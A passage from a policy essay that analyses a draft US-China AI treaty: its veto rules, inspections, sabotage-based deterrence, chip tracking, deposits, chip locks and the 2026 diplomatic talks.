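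This arrangement protects the staff in some ways. Neither power could dismiss the director-general on its own, whereas the United States and its supporters removed the head of the OPCW by winning a vote. The Technical Body would also have to give both powers all its information, so its staff couldn't withhold a finding to please one of them. But the director-general would need both powers' support for a second four-year term, and either power could block the budget, much as the United States blocked the appointment of judges at the WTO.

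For training, the veto favours caution. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a medium-sized run in writing before it can start, so if they disagree, the run does not start.

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another of hiding a data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a much better rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

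The Council also decides whether a member has broken the agreement and whether to demand that it surrender chips or to call for sanctions. In the two-developer game, if A's government can veto the penalty, the fine F is zero even if inspectors catch every breach. A then gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying, as it would without a treaty.

Countries without a seat on the Council have no veto, so the United States and China can punish a smaller member together if they agree that it has cheated. The body could therefore largely replace threats among the smaller members, but not between the two countries most able to build the forbidden AI.

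The draft fills this gap by allowing any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project to take "protective actions", including hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, these are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. The Council reviews each attack afterwards, but since it works by consensus, an attacker with a seat could block a finding against itself.

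The draft describes this deterrence as core to the agreement's effectiveness. The body would therefore give the United States and China information on which to base their threats, and might make those threats less likely to go wrong, but it wouldn't replace them.

### Relying on sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed relying on threats without a treaty body. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance if it sees one, and that the prospect of sabotage can deter both sides from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing a data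 centre.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rival states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough to know when to act. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes, including clearer lines that states must not cross, before it meets the usual conditions for deterrence.

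| Task | Draft agreement | Mutual sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | The Technical Body and the Council, with a veto for each power | Each power sets its own red lines |
| Inspecting | The Technical Body, American and Chinese inspectors, and spies | Mainly spies |
| Finding a breach | The Council, by consensus | Each power for itself |
| Choosing the penalty | The Council by consensus, or a party acting alone | Each power for itself |
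| Carrying it out | States | States |

The treaty's main advantage is in handling false alarms. Suppose neither power is cheating, but there is a 10 percent chance each year that one of them sees what looks like a forbidden project. If every alarm leads to sabotage, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 65 percent. If inspectors can visit and clear up four alarms in five, that chance falls to 18 percent. The draft also gives an accused country five days to explain itself before the dispute goes further.

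An innocent country would usually have good reason to let the inspectors in, since refusing might lead to an attack. But it might refuse anyway if the suspicious building also held military secrets, and the alarm would then be as dangerous as before.

Conflict could escalate under both arrangements. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on the steps between spying and war, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. The draft has clearer rules about when an attack must end, but its promise not to retaliate is weak, because a government whose data centres have just been bombed may deny that it cheated, and nobody could force it to keep the promise.

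Fear of escalation also weakens the threat. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a breach would be discovered, but only a 25 percent chance that B would then attack another nuclear power. To deter A in the two-developer game, the attack would have to lower A's payoff by almost 9, more than four times what A gains by cheating.

Sabotage also requires inspection, because a state can't sabotage a project it can't find. Inspectors would account for most of the world's chips, leaving spies with fewer to look for. But they would also give each power a list of the other's data centres, and Iran's experience suggests that a country afraid of attack may not want to provide one.

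### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divide the job into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect inspectors to succeed at the first task, because inspectors can cut the power to the building as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the fast memory the processors use.

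Hidden chips are the main problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, without deliberate concealment, chips become hard to find below about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent in other chips. A data centre of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In a test they cite, software for finding data centres in satellite images identified every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

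Records of who bought the chips help, but they leave large gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those in one place would make a secret data centre with 100,000 chips. They think it would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule it out.

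How much this matters depends on the limit inspectors enforce. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the lowest of the four that Koopmanschap and Barten list, and two of the others are 10²⁷. The table shows how long a hidden data centre would take to reach each limit. It uses the draft's assumption that chips run at half their maximum speed, and does not account for the difficulty of making many chips work together.

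| H100s or equivalent | Could outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably, though not certainly if hidden | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless somebody hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Often not | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Rarely | 4 months | 320 years |

A shipping container full of chips could therefore exceed the draft's limit in four months, while exceeding the higher limit in that time would take a data centre that is hard to hide. The higher limit is much easier to enforce, but it permits models trained with a thousand times as much computation, some of which might be dangerous. The draft's limit leaves a margin for safety, and a developer that secretly went slightly over it would probably gain very little.

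Both limits will become less safe if training methods keep improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 two years after that. The draft restricts research to slow this down, but acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Such a project would be very hard for inspectors to find.

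They would also find it harder to police how people use existing models than to detect the training of new ones. A chip running a permitted model might be answering customers' questions or doing forbidden research, and its electricity use may not show which.

The breaking point of 10,000 chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it relies on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which would be a treaty body's purpose.

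### Deposits paid in advance

A body without an army can still punish a country if it already holds something the country wants back. The simplest option is a cash deposit that each power pays when it joins.

Suppose a secret training run is worth $100 billion to a government. If inspectors discover it too late to take that gain away, the government's expected loss from forfeiting its deposit must exceed $100 billion to deter the run. If they discover it early enough to stop it, the government gains only when it escapes detection, so a smaller deposit is enough.

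| Chance of detection | Deposit needed if the cheat keeps its gain | Deposit needed if discovery removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| 90% | $111 billion | $11 billion |

Finding breaches early and often would cut the deposit from $200 billion to $11 billion, so members could save a lot of money by spending more on inspection. Mistaken confiscations increase the deposit required. If the body confiscates an innocent country's deposit 5 percent of the time, and a cheat keeps its gain, the deposit has to rise to $222 billion at 50 percent detection and $118 billion at 90 percent. An honest country would expect to lose about $11 billion and $6 billion respectively, which is a strong reason not to join.

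If a government values a decisive lead at $10 trillion and would keep it after being caught cheating, then even with a 90 percent chance of detection, deterring it would require a deposit of more than $11 trillion, which no country could pay.

Somebody also has to be able to seize the money. If China's deposit were in an American bank, the US government could take it whenever it liked, and if the deposit stayed in China, nobody outside China could take it. A neutral country could hold both deposits, but its government would face pressure from whichever power was about to lose its money. Dividing each deposit among several countries would help, because a cheat would have to intimidate all of them to get everything back.

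The rule for releasing the money matters as much as where it is held. If both powers have to agree before a deposit is confiscated, a country that cheats will refuse. The agreement could reverse the default, as snapback did with the sanctions on Iran, so that a country loses its deposit unless both powers agree to return it. But then a rival could refuse to return an honest country's money, and a country that expects to lose its deposit whatever it does has no reason to comply.

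If only the two powers vote, either the accused or the accuser decides the outcome. A third person has to break the tie. This could be a judge drawn by lot from a list both powers approved before any dispute began. Someone might bribe or threaten a single judge, so a panel would be safer. The draft allows the Council to add members, but under its consensus rule each new member would also have a veto. Deposits would work only if the powers accepted that others could outvote them.

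### Withholding chips

The body could also control the supply of chips. Under the draft, it would track every chip sale, and the Council would have to agree before any country could buy the machines that make chips. Here the veto would help with punishment, because neither the United States nor China would need to win a vote to block the sale of such machines to the other.

Withholding new chips would be a slow penalty, however. If a country's computing power would otherwise double every six months, losing access to new chips would leave it with half as much as expected after six months and a quarter after a year. A forbidden training run that needed four months on chips the country already owned would finish before the shortage had much effect. The penalty would also be unequal, because most of the crucial suppliers are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, and these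 countries would probably be much quicker to cut off China than to cut off the United States. China is also developing its own supply chain, so it may need foreign chips less each year.

Operating permits could work faster. The draft's commentary suggests building locks into new chips so that the chips keep running only if several countries renew their permission. If a country cheated, the others could let its permits expire, which would be far safer than bombing a data centre. Nobody would have to enter the country's territory, and it could get its chips running again by returning to the agreement.

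The commentary also mentions giving the United States and China switches that would permanently disable each other's chips, and moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. The draft requires none of these measures. It does allow remote switches that the Council could use, but a country with a veto could block their use on its own chips.

If either country could refuse to renew the other's permits, a country that cheated could no longer protect itself with its veto. But each could then switch off the AI systems that the other's businesses and hospitals depended on, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute. This would still be a coercive threat, though a reversible one. The permit system would also be a tempting target for hackers, since anyone who broke into it could shut down a country's AI.

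Locks secure enough for rivals to rely on don't exist yet. The draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop them, and its own estimate is that engineers could add them to existing chips in another year or two. A country could meanwhile hide a stock of chips without locks. Permits therefore work best after inspectors have found most of the existing chips, and they can't replace that search.

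### The talks in 2026

The two governments' actual talks are far from any of this. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits and mention no limits, inspectors or penalties.

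The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese network, an early warning might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

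This kind of channel is much more useful for accidents than for cheating. A government has a reason to report an accident that its rival might mistake for an attack, but it is unlikely to report its own forbidden project. Still, the draft treaty lists hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take now, and proposes building towards the full agreement in stages.

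US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, their third meeting of the year. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

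Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a promise is very hard to check, because outsiders can't see whether an officer considered a decision or just approved the computer's recommendation.

The friendly meeting came three days after the United States announced new restrictions on chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

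The rule shows that Washington can restrict China's access to chips without any treaty body. But it also makes withholding chips less useful as a penalty under a future agreement. A threat to cut off supplies deters a country only if it will keep receiving them when it complies, and these restrictions apply whether or not China limits its AI development. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones are available. If an agreement made such sales conditional on passing inspections, China would have something to lose by cheating.

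Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. A threat persuaded Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Syria then hid part of its programme. If China signed only to avoid losing trade, the agreement would need especially good inspections and a penalty that remained available after the signing.

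### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, rejects the idea of an agreement with China to slow down. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, unlike in the Cold War, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He also said China had already rejected a slowdown.

Whether Sacks is right about verification depends on what China would promise. If it promised not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, the United States would have a good chance of noticing a data centre large enough to break that promise in a few months. If it promised to stop research into better training methods, or to stay below the draft's much lower limit, Sacks would have a stronger case. But he doesn't account for the inspections an agreement could allow. Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence comes from public sources, whereas inspectors could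 enter buildings, read sales records and question staff.

China would have the same doubts about the United States. The draft treaty doesn't rely on countries to volunteer their chips, on the assumption that each will suspect the other of hiding some. Letting American and Chinese auditors into each other's organisations would also be a major change for both countries. In *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao says Chinese rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab. In the United States, outside evaluators have such access only when a company invites them.

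Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, answers doubts like Sacks's by arguing that a pact doesn't need trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That is right in principle, and arms control is supposed to work that way. But a council on which both the United States and China have a veto can't apply the brakes to either of them.

Other commentators would settle for much less. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that the two countries should forget about a grand bargain and try to learn enough about each other's fears and precautions to avoid a reckless race. It also reports a warning from a Chinese state-linked social media account that safety talks could become another way to contain China. More openness might reduce that suspicion, but over the past year only five of China's ten leading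 developers published safety test results with any of their models.

The two countries could test Sacks's claim by deliberately hiding chips from each other's inspectors, the kind of trial that Iraq's experience suggests. The results would give both governments evidence about whether a limited agreement was verifiable before either had given anything up.
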